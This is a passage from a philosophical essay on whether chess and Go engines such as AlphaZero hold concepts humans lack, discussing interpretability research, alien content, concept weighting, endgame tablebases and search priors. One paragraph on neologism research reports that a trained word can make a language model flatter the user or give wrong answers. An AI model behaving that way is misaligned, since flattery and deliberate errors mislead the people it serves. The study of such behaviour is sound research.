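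M−H is also easy to fill if any difference in where a concept's boundary falls makes it a different concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even the concepts machines and people seem to share would turn out to differ on careful inspection. But if any such difference counts, any two people also have concepts the other lacks. Kim (2023) accepted this in a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, saying that M will never equal H, since this doesn't happen even between two humans. Two grandmasters may disagree about whether a king is safe, and nobody concludes that one has a concept the other lacks. The claim that engines have concepts humans lack is only interesting if M−H contains groupings that would help people play better and that they couldn't easily assemble for themselves.

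Kim's main reason for taking M−H seriously is that researchers have gone wrong by ignoring it. For years they used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's classification. In 2018 she and her colleagues found that the maps looked almost the same after they had randomised the network's weights. Kim thinks researchers had pretended M was the same as H because they had nothing better, and so deluded themselves that they might understand the machines. This is a good reason not to read human concepts into an engine, but it isn't evidence that engines have concepts of their own, because a method that gives almost the same picture for a random network reveals very little about the trained one.

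### From unexplained success to a missing concept

Kim and her colleagues don't set out their case as a formal argument, but it can be put in four steps:

1. Engines consistently beat the best human players, partly with moves that experts had rejected, so the moves aren't just lucky.
2. An engine that chooses well in many new positions must be responding to something those positions have in common.
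3. Experts can't say, in their own vocabulary, what the positions have in common.
4. So the engine tracks something that this vocabulary leaves out.

The third step needs careful wording, because commentators can explain most engine moves once they have seen what follows. Kim accepts that people may be able to explain move 37 in retrospect, in pages of detail, but argues that they don't know how to generalise it. A teacher can show a student why the move worked in that game but can't tell the student when to play a similar one.

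AlphaZero's training also supports the argument. It included no human games, so nothing in it pushed the engine to sort positions the way people do. The engine must sort them somehow, because its network evaluates positions it has never seen and is far too small to store each one. Hewitt and colleagues add that the gap between human and machine concepts should widen as machines become superhuman, since by definition people do not yet know how to do what such machines can.

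The argument depends mainly on the step from the experts' failure to explain the moves to a gap in their vocabulary. People often follow a pattern they can't state, even though they have all the words they would need. Nearly every English speaker says "big red ball" rather than "red big ball", but few could give the rule, which is that size comes before colour. Go players might likewise know every feature an engine responds to and be unable to say how it balances them. The engine may also have calculated further than they can, in which case the explanation is a long list of variations. The second step could also be false. An engine's success might come from thousands of small, unrelated patterns, so that the positions in which it plays a certain kind of move have nothing in common worth naming.

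Move 37 is an awkward example. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo "may have had a general concept" behind the move, which they describe as a pattern it recognised on the board. But AlphaGo's policy network gave the move a very low prior probability, so if AlphaGo recognised a pattern, it did so when the value network evaluated the position after the move, or in positions the search reached later. AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences are a better example, because that program learned from its own games to prefer them.

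### Alien content

Cappelen and Dever use the term "alien content" for content that humans do not or cannot express. They describe their discussion as exploratory and aim to show that AI systems could have such content, a weaker claim than Kim's. The abstract of their *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) opens with AlphaGo playing chess, although AlphaGo played only Go. They mention neither AlphaGo nor chess in the body of the manuscript. They argue from data mining, maps and the language model GPT-3, so extending their case to game engines requires some further argument.

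In their data-mining example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather data, crime reports, traffic records and much else. The system identifies one factor as crucial and flags some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure as having it. The factor may be a disease that nobody had noticed, which would only need a name. Or it may cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence" so badly that we have no word or phrase for it.

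Even then, we would know that the content was a predicate the system was applying, an expression that is true of some things and false of others, as "is an outpost" is true of some squares. We might learn an unfamiliar predicate from examples or find one of our own that is close to it.

The content of an AI system's representations could also be unfamiliar in form. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI system that makes maps and can redesign its own methods. Its maps might no longer contain symbols for single objects, might mix spatial relations with political ones, and might be drawn in a geometry people find unnatural, until nobody could recognise them as maps. They also suggest that GPT-3's sentences, if they mean anything, might express constraints on probabilities rather than claims that are true or false.

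The argument from surprising play requires only that there be a predicate we don't have. If AlphaGo Zero tracked a property that some Go positions have and others lack, we could express it in an ordinary sentence, "this position is F", once we knew what F meant. The activations inside the network might have a stranger form, but strong and surprising moves are not evidence that they do.

#### Why translation might fail

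Some philosophers doubt that content could be alien in either way. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson described radical translation, in which a translator begins with no knowledge of a language and works out what its speakers mean from what they do and say in various circumstances. If this method always produces a translation, then we can express any content an engine has.

Cappelen and Dever give two reasons why the method might fail. The translator might see that the alien is sorting things into categories but find that no human category sorts them the same way. The method also relies on the speaker having beliefs and desires, acting rationally, or knowing things, and AI systems may do none of these.

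Game engines are easier to translate in the second respect than most AI systems. AlphaZero may not want anything, but the moves it chooses reliably lead to wins, and the rules define what a win is. A translator can therefore treat its moves as attempts to win and its evaluations as estimates of how likely it is to succeed. Only the first reason could apply to engines, but it is the claim Kim is trying to establish, so it can't be used to support her argument.

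### Bridging and integration

If we can't translate an engine's content, we may still have other ways to deal with it. One, which Cappelen and Dever call bridging, is to match the alien content to content of our own that is close enough to be useful. The two contents might be similar, or one might be part of the other, as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows.

Chess writers routinely match what a network responds to with an idea their readers already have, as when they say that AlphaZero likes to leave the opponent's pieces with nowhere useful to go. The match may be loose. Schut and colleagues object that such summaries, including Sadler and Regan's, still interpret the machine's concepts (M) in terms of human ones (H). Hewitt and colleagues consider it too vague to say that AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage, because the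 description is true but does little to help predict what the engine will do.

A bridge can also connect contents of different forms if they play similar roles. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they differ in meaning, but a listener who treats one as the other will still understand the speaker well enough. An engine's prior of 0.4 for a knight move is perhaps more like an inclination than a statement, but we can still match it to the statement "this knight move deserves a serious look", which plays much the same part in a human player's thinking.

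The other option is integration, in which we acquire the alien content ourselves. The obvious method is to coin a word and defer to the machine about what it means. Cappelen and Dever's made-up word is "gloobish". Imagine that one activation in Leela's network is high in certain middlegames, that grandmasters can't see what these have in common, and that commentators start calling them gloobish. The commentators could be deferring to Leela in either of two ways:

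- With semantic deference, the deference is part of the word's meaning. "Gloobish" means "has whatever feature this activation picks out". If the developers retrain Leela and the activation now responds to trapped bishops, positions with trapped bishops become gloobish.
- With metasemantic deference, the engine settles which feature the word stands for, but the word then simply means that feature. After the same retraining, the gloobish positions are the ones they always were, and the activation is no longer a guide to them.

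Semantic deference is easy but gains us almost nothing. Cappelen and Dever compare it to stipulating that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek, which we can do without learning any Greek. They want metasemantic deference, which would bring the content into our language, but they are less sure that it is possible. Deferring to someone may require thinking that they know more than we do, and an engine may not know anything. The kind of deference that fixes meanings between people may also fail to fix them between people and machines. That depends on what gives an engine's states their content, which might be quite unlike what gives human words theirs.

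Even successful deference would not give players a new concept in the sense that matters here. A beginner who hears a commentator say "zugzwang" (a position in which a player would be better off not having to move) can repeat the word and mean what the commentator means. But if she can't recognise the next zugzwang she meets, she doesn't yet have the concept. By contrast, some Go professionals say they develop a gut feeling for engine moves that they can't explain. They may have picked up a grouping from the engine without having a word for it.

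### How alien an engine's content could be

The philosopher Matti Eklund accepts that there could be alien languages but sets a higher standard for what counts as one. *AI and Alien Languages*, his response to Cappelen and Dever, compares their data-mining example to Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Nobody sorts things this way, and some predicates of this kind may be so odd that people could never learn them in practice. Eklund thinks it rather obvious that a language could contain such predicates. He doesn't call the language alien for that reason, because the predicates work grammatically and logically just as "green" does.

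By this standard, Kim could be right about move 37 even if nothing in AlphaGo was alien. Eklund reserves the word "alien" for differences in structure, and a grouping of Go positions that no player had thought of would only add one more predicate. An alien language might build its sentences from parts that are neither names nor predicates, or describe the world without using anything that is true or false.

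Eklund raises two questions about any supposed example, and both apply to neural networks. One is whether it represents anything at all. Anyone can invent strings of symbols and pair them with possible states of the world, but the pairing alone may not make them representations. Likewise, a pattern of activations that merely correlates with outposts may not represent them.

His other question is whether a language that looks strange also has strange content. A language might contain the sentence "mortal senile wise", which doesn't look like any English sentence. If its speakers use it to say that something is mortal, senile and wise, its content is ordinary. An engine's list of several thousand activations doesn't look like a sentence either, but part of its content may be that White's king is in danger.

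Eklund believes that structurally alien languages are possible, mainly because he sees no good reason to rule them out and rejects the arguments that they're impossible. He adds that if an AI system developed its own language, we would have no reason to assume that the language was structured like a human one. He doesn't claim that any existing system has such a language.

### New words for machine concepts

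If people lack words for what an engine represents, they could invent some. Hewitt and colleagues propose doing this systematically. They argue that a good new word has a useful level of detail. A complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed to help anyone understand the network, and a remark about its general style is too vague. Chess players developed "fork" and "pin" by playing and discussing games, and these words let them talk about a position without describing every piece.

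They also think new words would guard against wishful interpretation. Calling an activation "sentiment" because it seems to track sentiment in text suggests that it matches the human idea. They would rather label it something like "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that the two probably differ. The same caution would make sense for an activation that seems to track king safety.

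Hewitt and colleagues agree that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing language, if at length, but argue that long descriptions make communication impractical. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good reason to coin words. But if we can always describe a concept in existing language, a new word for it may be only a convenient abbreviation, which weakens the claim that machines have concepts beyond our vocabulary.

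The method has so far been tried on language models rather than game engines. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of the concept. The word can then change the model's behaviour, for instance by making it flatter the user or give wrong answers. They also ask the model to describe what the word means. To check the description, they put it in a prompt in place of the word and see whether it has the same effect.

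Some of the descriptions contained "machine-only synonyms", words that seem unrelated to the concept to a human reader but produce similar behaviour in the model. These are the closest the results come to evidence for M−H, and they show that the model treats some words as alike that people would not. But this may be a useless accident of training, so something can be in M−H without being knowledge.

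*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero, built on a language model, that could tutor chess players. It would work out what a player already understood, introduce a concept with a name such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles to teach it step by step. The real AlphaZero can't discuss its moves, so people would have to find the concept in its network before they could name it.

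### Whether "not yet" means "never"

Cappelen and Dever's definition covers both content that humans do not express and content that they cannot express. The evidence from games is relevant only to the first, since it shows at most that players in 2016 had no words for something. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary by Kim's colleagues of the work on new words, makes a similarly limited claim, that human languages "as they exist now" are not up to the challenge. In her Stanford lecture, Kim described move 37 as something humans have yet to represent.

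One of Kim's own examples is the Korean word *jeong*, which has no English equivalent. She describes it as an affection somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows over time. She thinks outsiders would need to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it fully, but they could learn it. So English speakers' lack of a word for *jeong* isn't evidence that they can't acquire the concept.

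To say that a grouping of chess positions "cannot be expressed" must mean that no human could learn to use it, however well it was explained or taught. Read literally, the phrase is false of any such grouping, because a long enough list could specify it. But readers might not be able to work out from the list what the positions have in common. If they were given a list of every position that White can win, for example, they would not learn from it that White can win them all.

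The view that engines have concepts humans lack requires a premise about human limits as well as one about engines. Perhaps an engine groups positions in a way that requires weighing more features at once than anyone can keep in mind. Kim thinks there may be things that are "just impossible for current human intelligence to understand", which is plausible, but she gives no example from chess or Go.

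Such an example would be hard to identify. A grouping that players learned would not be beyond them, and if they failed to learn it, a sceptic could say that it was not a concept but a jumble of patterns that happened to win games. One way to answer the sceptic would be to teach the grouping to a second network. If that network learned from a few examples to sort new positions as the first one does, and grandmasters couldn't do so after years of training, there would be a real case for a concept that humans cannot acquire. Schut and colleagues already test whether another AI system can learn the concepts they extract from AlphaZero, but they do this to choose which ones to teach to people.

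## The view that engines weigh familiar concepts differently

Perhaps the engines have the same concepts as human players and differ only in how much weight they give each one. On this view, AlphaZero's choices depend on material, space (how much of the board a side controls), piece activity and king safety, as a trained player's do, but it trades one for another at different rates. It also never learned the rules of thumb that make people dismiss some of these trades without considering them.

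Commentators often say that AlphaZero weighs familiar chess concepts differently. Kasparov (2018) writes in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* that the program "prioritizes piece activity over material" and re-evaluates concepts as basic as the relative values of the pieces. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) say in *AlphaZero*, an announcement that draws on Sadler and Regan's analysis, that the program seems to place less value on material. They add that it discovered king safety and pawn structure for itself during training.

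Schut and colleagues accept part of this view. They conjecture that AlphaZero has "different priors" about which concepts matter in a position. A prior here is a starting assumption, not the probability a policy network gives a move. Chess teachers have three golden rules for the opening: control the centre, develop your pieces and bring your king to safety. Players who have learned these rules may concentrate on moves that follow them, whereas AlphaZero was never taught them. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero's different priors may lead to superhuman uses of familiar concepts, but also to new concepts.

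Giving a concept a different weight is not quite the same as lacking a rule of thumb. A player who gives space a low value may consider a sacrifice for space and reject it, while a player who has learned never to advance the pawns in front of the king may not consider doing so. In one position that Schut and colleagues showed to a grandmaster, AlphaZero's plan included advancing a pawn in front of its own king. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster could explain what the plan achieved but still called the pawn advance "not natural".

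### A sacrifice scored two ways

A made-up example with only two concepts shows how new play can come from old concepts. Suppose a human player scores a position as

material + 0.3 · space,

and an engine scores it as

material + 0.8 · space.

A sacrifice leaves material at −2 and space at +3. The human scores the result as −2 + 0.9 = −1.1, and the engine scores it as −2 + 2.4 = +0.4. If the alternative is a quiet move that leaves both at zero, the human plays the quiet move and the engine sacrifices. If every master used the human's weights, none would have made the sacrifice, so the move would be new. But both formulas use the same concepts, material and space.

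In return for two points of material, the engine needs more than 2.5 units of space and the human needs nearly 6.7, so they disagree only when the sacrifice gains an amount between the two. A human who studied enough of these cases could work out the engine's exchange rate and adopt it. Go players may have done something similar with the early 3-3 invasion, when they changed their minds about how much an outward-facing wall was worth. If so, they learned something valuable, but not a new concept.

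Even if an engine weighs a concept correctly for its own play, that weight may be wrong for a person. AlphaZero's value network learned from self-play, so a weight of 0.8 for space would reflect what space is worth when AlphaZero plays both sides. A human with the same advantage may get less out of it, because they have to find the right plan while short of time. Schut and colleagues point out that people have limited energy and often choose continuations in which they are less likely to go wrong. Kasparov thinks that AlphaZero's style "reflects the truth" because the program didn't inherit a programmer's prejudices, but the style may also reflect how well AlphaZero plays the positions it aims for.

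### Whether AlphaZero's weights are unusual

The weight of 0.8 is invented, and researchers' measurements of AlphaZero don't support it. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the value network's output from weighted sums of familiar concepts. They began with only the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 of the million training steps, the weights were close to the usual piece values.

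*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimated the values of the pieces from the results of AlphaZero's games against itself. It put a knight at 3.05 pawns, a bishop at 3.33, a rook at 5.63 and a queen at 9.5. The textbook values are 3, 3, 5 and 9, so if AlphaZero re-evaluated the pieces, as Kasparov says, it reached nearly the same values.

McGrath and colleagues then used six broader terms from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, scaled to make their weights comparable. Material began to matter first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility. Space began to matter late in training and had a comparatively low weight.

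This is evidence against the simplest version of the view, that AlphaZero values space unusually highly in every position. But the weight is low only compared with AlphaZero's other weights. McGrath and colleagues didn't fit the same formula to human judgments, so human players might give space even less weight. Stockfish's terms also don't exactly match commentators' concepts, and some of what commentators call activity probably counts as mobility in Stockfish.

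There is better evidence that changing the emphasis on a familiar concept can change the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela's policy network on chess puzzles that have one clearly winning line. They worked out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping early produced the winning move but the complete network chose another. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

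To find out what had changed between the layers, they calculated

Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)],

where the sum runs over the legal moves m, p(m) is the probability that a layer gives the move, and c is one of Stockfish's terms, such as king safety. The result shows how much a layer favours moves that increase c. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected their own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

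Sandmann and colleagues then altered the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved. Altering the activations in random directions helped much less.

So a change of emphasis can be enough to turn a quiet move into a sacrifice, as the weighting view predicts. But Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever Leela represents. The researchers also chose their changes to the activations by calculating how they would affect the network's moves, so they haven't shown that the network stores a separate weight for safety. They tested only one network, and puzzle solutions aren't novel play, since human players find them too.

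### Weights that depend on the position

An engine could weigh space normally on average but very highly in certain positions. Suppose its weight on space is 0.2, but rises by 0.3 if the enemy king is exposed and by another 0.3 if the central pawns are locked, which makes it harder for the opponent to break out. The same sacrifice scores −1.4 if neither condition holds, −0.5 if one does and +0.4 if both do.

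Suppose also that both conditions hold in 10 per cent of positions and exactly one holds in 20 per cent. The engine's average weight is then 0.32, almost the same as the human's 0.3. Researchers who looked for a single weight might conclude that the engine valued space much as people do, even though, when both conditions hold, it would make a sacrifice that the human rejects.

Schut and colleagues analyse a line calculated by AlphaZero in which the value of a queen sacrifice depends on the position of one pawn. White gives up the queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, a loss of two points by the usual count, and then continues to develop its pieces. White is better if Black's h-pawn has advanced one square to h6, because Black's king is then vulnerable, but White is lost if the pawn is still on h7, even though what White gets for the queen looks much the same in both cases. AlphaZero's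 plan began with a bishop move that provoked the pawn's advance.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a commentary on the Lichess website, discusses the same line and argues that weighing ideas against each other is often harder than finding them. This supports the weighting view, although the commentary also suggests that the grandmasters missed some moves because they calculate less well than AlphaZero.

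Hand-written engines also had weights that varied with the position. *nlproject / src /evaluate.cpp*, a copy of Stockfish's old evaluation code on Hugging Face, counts space only while enough pieces remain on the board. Calling this a new concept would be odd, because a player can state the condition in a few words and follow it.

### When a combination becomes a concept

In the made-up example, the two conditions pick out positions with an exposed enemy king and locked central pawns. The engine uses this group of positions only to adjust the weight it gives to space. If it also used the group to decide when to exchange queens and where to advance its pawns, we would have good reason to say that it had a concept of such positions. But the concept's content still wouldn't be novel, because a player can put it together from two familiar conditions.

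Human chess theory has named many combinations like this. Compensation is whatever a player has in return for lost material, such as active pieces or an exposed enemy king. A player has the initiative when the opponent has to keep responding to threats. Both words group positions that may look different, and they let players make general claims, for example that exchanging queens often ends an initiative. A player who didn't know the words could learn them from a short explanation and a few examples.

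AlphaZero's play sometimes fits these existing names. Schut and colleagues showed a grandmaster a position in which AlphaZero, a pawn down, planned a slow advance on the king's side. The grandmaster summed up the position in familiar terms, as "Compensation, zero counterplay", but admitted to having missed one of the queen moves in the plan.

Concepts that seem basic can also be combinations of simpler ones. According to Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2*, the engine's king-safety term combined attacks on the king, possible checks, the king's shelter and the position of the defenders. In the copy of the code, an attacking knight has a weight of 76 and an attacking queen only 14. If another engine swapped these weights, we could accurately say either that it weighed attackers differently or that it had a different concept of king safety. Which description we choose depends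 partly on which concepts we treat as basic.

McGrath and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when they couldn't accurately predict the threats term in Stockfish's evaluation from AlphaZero's activations. They couldn't tell whether AlphaZero valued threats differently or represented them in a form that their method missed.

A term in an engine can also differ from the chess concept it is named after. NextChessMove's *Adjust initiative in pure pawn endgames* describes how Stockfish's developers changed its "initiative" term for endgames with only kings and pawns, because a small advantage is often enough to win them. The term therefore partly reflects how easily an advantage can be turned into a win, which is not what players usually mean by the initiative.

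### Whether a long enough formula makes every concept familiar

Some familiar concepts can't be expressed as a weighted sum of simpler ones. One is "bishops on opposite colours", where each side has one bishop left and exactly one of the two moves on light squares. Such endgames are often drawn. A weighted sum of two facts, whether White's bishop moves on light squares and whether Black's does, can't pick them out. If either fact alone adds a point, both together add two, when they should add nothing. The formula also needs a term for both facts being true. Beginners easily understand the concept, so a concept can require more than weighing and still be easy to build from simpler ones.

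The best objection to the idea that an engine's complicated combinations can be new concepts is that a formula with enough terms that combine features can express anything. With three yes-or-no features, a formula with eight coefficients can match any scoring of the positions that the features distinguish. With 20 features, it needs 1,048,576 coefficients. If the features are detailed enough to identify every position, some such formula will reproduce AlphaZero's value network exactly. Someone could then insist that the network only combines familiar concepts, though in a very long formula.

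The mathematics is correct, but nothing could count as novel by this standard, as with a list of a million arrangements of pieces. The objection would also make the weighting view impossible to refute, because the view would be compatible with any discovery about AlphaZero.

The reply is that a usable concept must be short enough to learn and apply. Schut and colleagues similarly define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful, can be taught and contains nothing irrelevant. A player who had to learn a million unrelated coefficients would need about a million examples, and those examples would not help the player with the next case. But a player who understands opposite-coloured bishops can recognise them anywhere on the board after seeing a few examples.

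But combining familiar terms in a short rule doesn't guarantee good play. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) tested seven rules for tactics such as forks, pins and checks on 325,830 positions from online games. They used two engines to compare the moves that the rules suggested with each engine's own best moves. Five of the rules did better than random moves when scored by an engine trained to play like a beginner, but all seven did worse than random when scored by Stockfish.

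This was preliminary work with a handful of simple rules, so better short rules may exist. The rules suggest a fork or a check whenever one is available, even when it is a bad move. A strong player also needs to know when a fork is worth playing, and that may be much harder to state briefly.

The length of the shortest description also depends on the vocabulary. Someone who could only list pairs of squares would need 2,048 pairs to specify opposite-coloured bishops. A grouping that takes thousands of clauses to describe in chess players' vocabulary might be simple to describe using features that an engine's network already computes. If the engine applied such a grouping reliably to new positions, it would have a concept that players couldn't easily build from their own concepts. If the grouping had no short description in any vocabulary, it would be more like a long list of exceptions.

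People may be able to learn something even if it takes many words to describe. Some Go professionals develop a gut feeling for engine moves, which may reflect a grouping they can't describe, or only an unnoticed change in how much weight they give to territory and influence. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could find positions that match in every feature the professionals can name, and test whether their gut feeling still picks out the ones where the engine would play a particular move.

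## The view that calculation explains the surprising moves

An engine with the same concepts as a master, weighted the same way, would still play moves the master rejects if it looked further ahead. Suppose both judge positions by material alone. A master who stops calculating once the queen is gone would reject a queen sacrifice, but a program that searches nine moves further would play it after finding that the line wins back the queen and a rook as well. The program needs no concept of attack or initiative to find the sacrifice. Plaat writes that researchers of his generation learned to make programs search every move, because moves that look harmless can lead to deep attacks.

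On this view, a surprising move comes from a long calculation, and there is no concept behind it for anyone to learn. This is clearly true of one kind of program, the endgame tablebase.

### Perfect play from a table

An endgame tablebase is a stored table that gives the result of perfect play for every position with a particular set of pieces. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built one of the first, for king and queen against king and rook. He explained the method to the chess writer Frederic Friedel, who retells it in ChessBase's *How God plays chess*. If White has the queen, it works backwards from checkmate like this:

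1. The program lists every legal position with these four pieces, about 1.9 million in all, and marks with a 0 each position in which Black is in checkmate.
2. It takes back one white move from each of these positions, in every possible way. White can give mate in one move from any position it reaches, so it marks those positions with a 1.
3. It takes back one black move from each position marked 1. If every legal black move in the resulting position leads to a position that already has a mark, Black can't escape, and the program marks the position with a 2.
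4. It repeats the last two steps with higher numbers until no more positions receive a mark.

The marks count single moves by either side. The highest mark was 61, so White needs at most 31 moves of its own to win from any marked position. More than 1.7 million positions received a mark, and White can't force a win from the others.

To play the ending, a program looks up the position after each of its legal moves. If it has the queen, it picks the move that leads to the lowest mark. If it has the rook, it picks the move that leads to the highest mark or to a position without one. The program needs only the rules of chess for this, so nobody has to tell it that the defending king is in more danger at the edge of the board or that the rook should stay close to its king.

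### Wins that masters could not explain

In 1991 Lewis Stiller computed several endings with six pieces. One was king, rook and knight against king and two knights, which experts had thought was generally drawn. White wins about 78 per cent of the positions, and the longest win takes 262 moves. (In a tournament it would be a draw, because a player can claim one after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.)

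ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* describes the solution. At the start there are no threats and the two sides' pieces aren't in contact, yet White's only winning move is king to e6. The article quotes Helmut Conrady, who writes that only Caissa, the goddess of chess, knows why. Eleven of White's first 14 moves are the only ones that keep the win, as are all ten from move 125 to move 134. White sometimes seems to make no progress for dozens of moves, then appears to restrict the black knights, then releases them for another 30 or 40 moves.

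Friedel once tested Kasparov on an ending of this kind. Kasparov was preparing for a world championship match with four leading analysts, and Friedel showed them two positions from the middle of a 200-move win. White needed eight exact moves to get from one to the other, and any other move would have let Black draw. Friedel asked only which position came first. After a few minutes the team laughed and said it was impossible to tell, because the positions looked equivalent. The test was too short to show that nobody could learn to tell them apart. But in most endings a master can tell whether White is making progress, and Kasparov and his analysts could not do so here.

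Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, wanted to know whether experts could learn such endings by studying the tables. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) describe two attempts in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*. In the first, John Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied king and two bishops against king and knight. An 1851 textbook had given the side with the knight a defensive set-up that was supposed to draw, but Thompson's table showed that the bishops generally win. When the researchers later tested Roycroft, he had mastered only part of the ending.

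The second attempt used king and queen against king and two bishops, which the researchers thought would be even harder. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest wins and asked them to divide it into phases. This was a good test of whether the grandmasters had concepts for the ending, because dividing it into phases requires some way of grouping the positions. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had apparently awed the grandmasters, though the ten who didn't reply may have been busy.

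People can learn some of these endings completely. Peter Leko, who later played for the world championship, was 14 when he stayed at Friedel's house and failed to win with the queen against the rook when the computer defended from its table. By breakfast the next day he had worked out the strategy in his head while lying in bed, and he then beat the computer with flawless play.

Leko's opponent contained only a list of numbers, yet it helped him learn something he could use in new positions. So even when Go professionals develop a feeling for an engine's moves, the engine still may not group positions as they now do. They may have found a pattern in its play for themselves.

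#### Whether a tablebase has concepts

A tablebase does group positions, such as all those marked 31, but any player understands the idea they share, which is that White can force mate in 16 moves. The table also can't apply its grouping to new cases. If someone adds a pawn, the table has no entry for the resulting position. In the terms used earlier, a tablebase combines new play with old content.

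Michie and Hayes-Michie didn't think the concepts were already in the table either. They wanted a separate program to derive concepts from it that could be taught to human experts. They were especially interested in problems so complex that experts have no effective concepts for them and can't construct any. Michie and Hayes-Michie couldn't check a table by asking whether its moves made sense, and the only method they knew was to build a second table from scratch and compare the two.

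Tablebases therefore refute the simplest argument for machine concepts, which infers that an engine has a concept no human has because it plays superhuman moves that nobody can explain. They don't refute the more careful version, which relies on the engine choosing well in positions new to it, because a tablebase only looks up positions it already stores. AlphaZero faces new positions in nearly every game.

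Some engines use tablebases in their search. When a line of play reaches a position with few enough pieces, the engine looks up the result instead of estimating it. Such an engine can play a baffling move with ten pieces on the board because the move leads by force to a position that the tablebase lists as won. The line and that one tablebase entry then explain the move.

### Deep Blue's rook move

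Some surprising moves don't come from calculation. In the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue was losing when it moved a rook to d1 on move 44, for no apparent reason. Kasparov replied and Deep Blue's team resigned. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told him a bug had caused the move. The program had failed to select a move, so a safeguard picked one at random.

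According to the same book, Kasparov discussed the move with Friedel that evening and found a more impressive explanation. He thought Deep Blue might have rejected the more natural move because it had calculated that this move also lost, more than 20 moves later.

The evidence for the bug is fairly strong, because Campbell helped to build the program and had no obvious reason to invent a fault in it. What Kasparov believed and how much it mattered are less certain. Campbell said only that the bug may have led Kasparov to misunderstand what Deep Blue could do, and any effect on his play later in the match is speculation. Still, the story shows how easily a strong player can read deep thought into a move that the program chose at random. A random move can look as strange as a brilliant one, so strangeness alone is not evidence that an engine used a concept or even calculated.

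### What "one in ten thousand" measures

AlphaGo's search selected Move 37, so the move wasn't random. People who attribute the move to search often say that its prior was 1 in 10,000, but Google's account of the match gave that figure as the chance that a human would play the move. Hassabis doesn't mention the figure in his essay on the match's tenth anniversary.

The prior and the chance of a human playing the move are the same number only if the search took its priors from a network trained to predict human moves and used that network's probabilities unchanged. The AlphaGo design that DeepMind published in 2016 did take its priors from such a network. But Hassabis writes that AlphaGo learned which moves were plausible first from human games and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. If the priors used in Seoul also reflected this self-play, they were no longer estimates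 of what a human would play.

Programmers can also adjust a network's probabilities before the search uses them, for example by raising each one to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If the favourite move has a probability of 0.6 and no other move comes close, squaring turns a probability of 1 in 10,000 into roughly 1 in 36 million. A prior of 0.0001 is therefore reasonable for an example, but AlphaGo's search may have used a different one for move 37.

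### How the search comes to choose an unlikely move

Suppose that values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and that the constant c in the selection rule is 1. Move A has a prior of 0.6 and an average value that stays at 0.50. Move B has a prior of 0.0001, and the program gives it a starting value of 0.50 until the search has tried it. If we ignore all other moves, A receives every visit at first, and the search tries B once

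0.50 + 0.0001 · √N > 0.50 + 0.6 · √N / (1 + N).

The two values and √N cancel, leaving 1 + N > 0.6 / 0.0001, so the search first tries B after about 6,000 passes. If other moves share the rest of the prior and are also worth 0.50, the search has to visit them too, and the total rises to about 10,000.

Now suppose the program starts untried moves at 0, the value of a certain loss. B's bonus must then cover the whole difference of 0.50 plus A's small bonus. This requires 0.0001 · √N to exceed 0.50, so N must be more than 25 million. At AlphaZero's chess speed of about 60,000 positions per second, 6,000 passes take a tenth of a second and 25 million take about seven minutes.

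The constant c doesn't affect the first result, because it multiplies both bonuses, but it does affect the second. If c is 5 instead of 1, the search tries B after about 1 million passes rather than 25 million. The same prior can delay a move negligibly or effectively rule it out, depending on settings that have nothing to do with Go, so we can't tell from a low prior how much calculation the engine needed to find the move.

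Trying B once isn't enough for the engine to play it. In the first case, B's bonus is less than 0.008 when the search first tries it, and the visit cuts that bonus in half. What happens next depends almost entirely on how the value network rates the position after B:

| First estimate of B's value | Total passes before the search tries B again |
| --- | --- |
| 0.55 | about 6,000 (at once) |
| 0.50 | about 12,000 |
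| 0.48 | about 183,000 |
| 0.45 | about 1 million |

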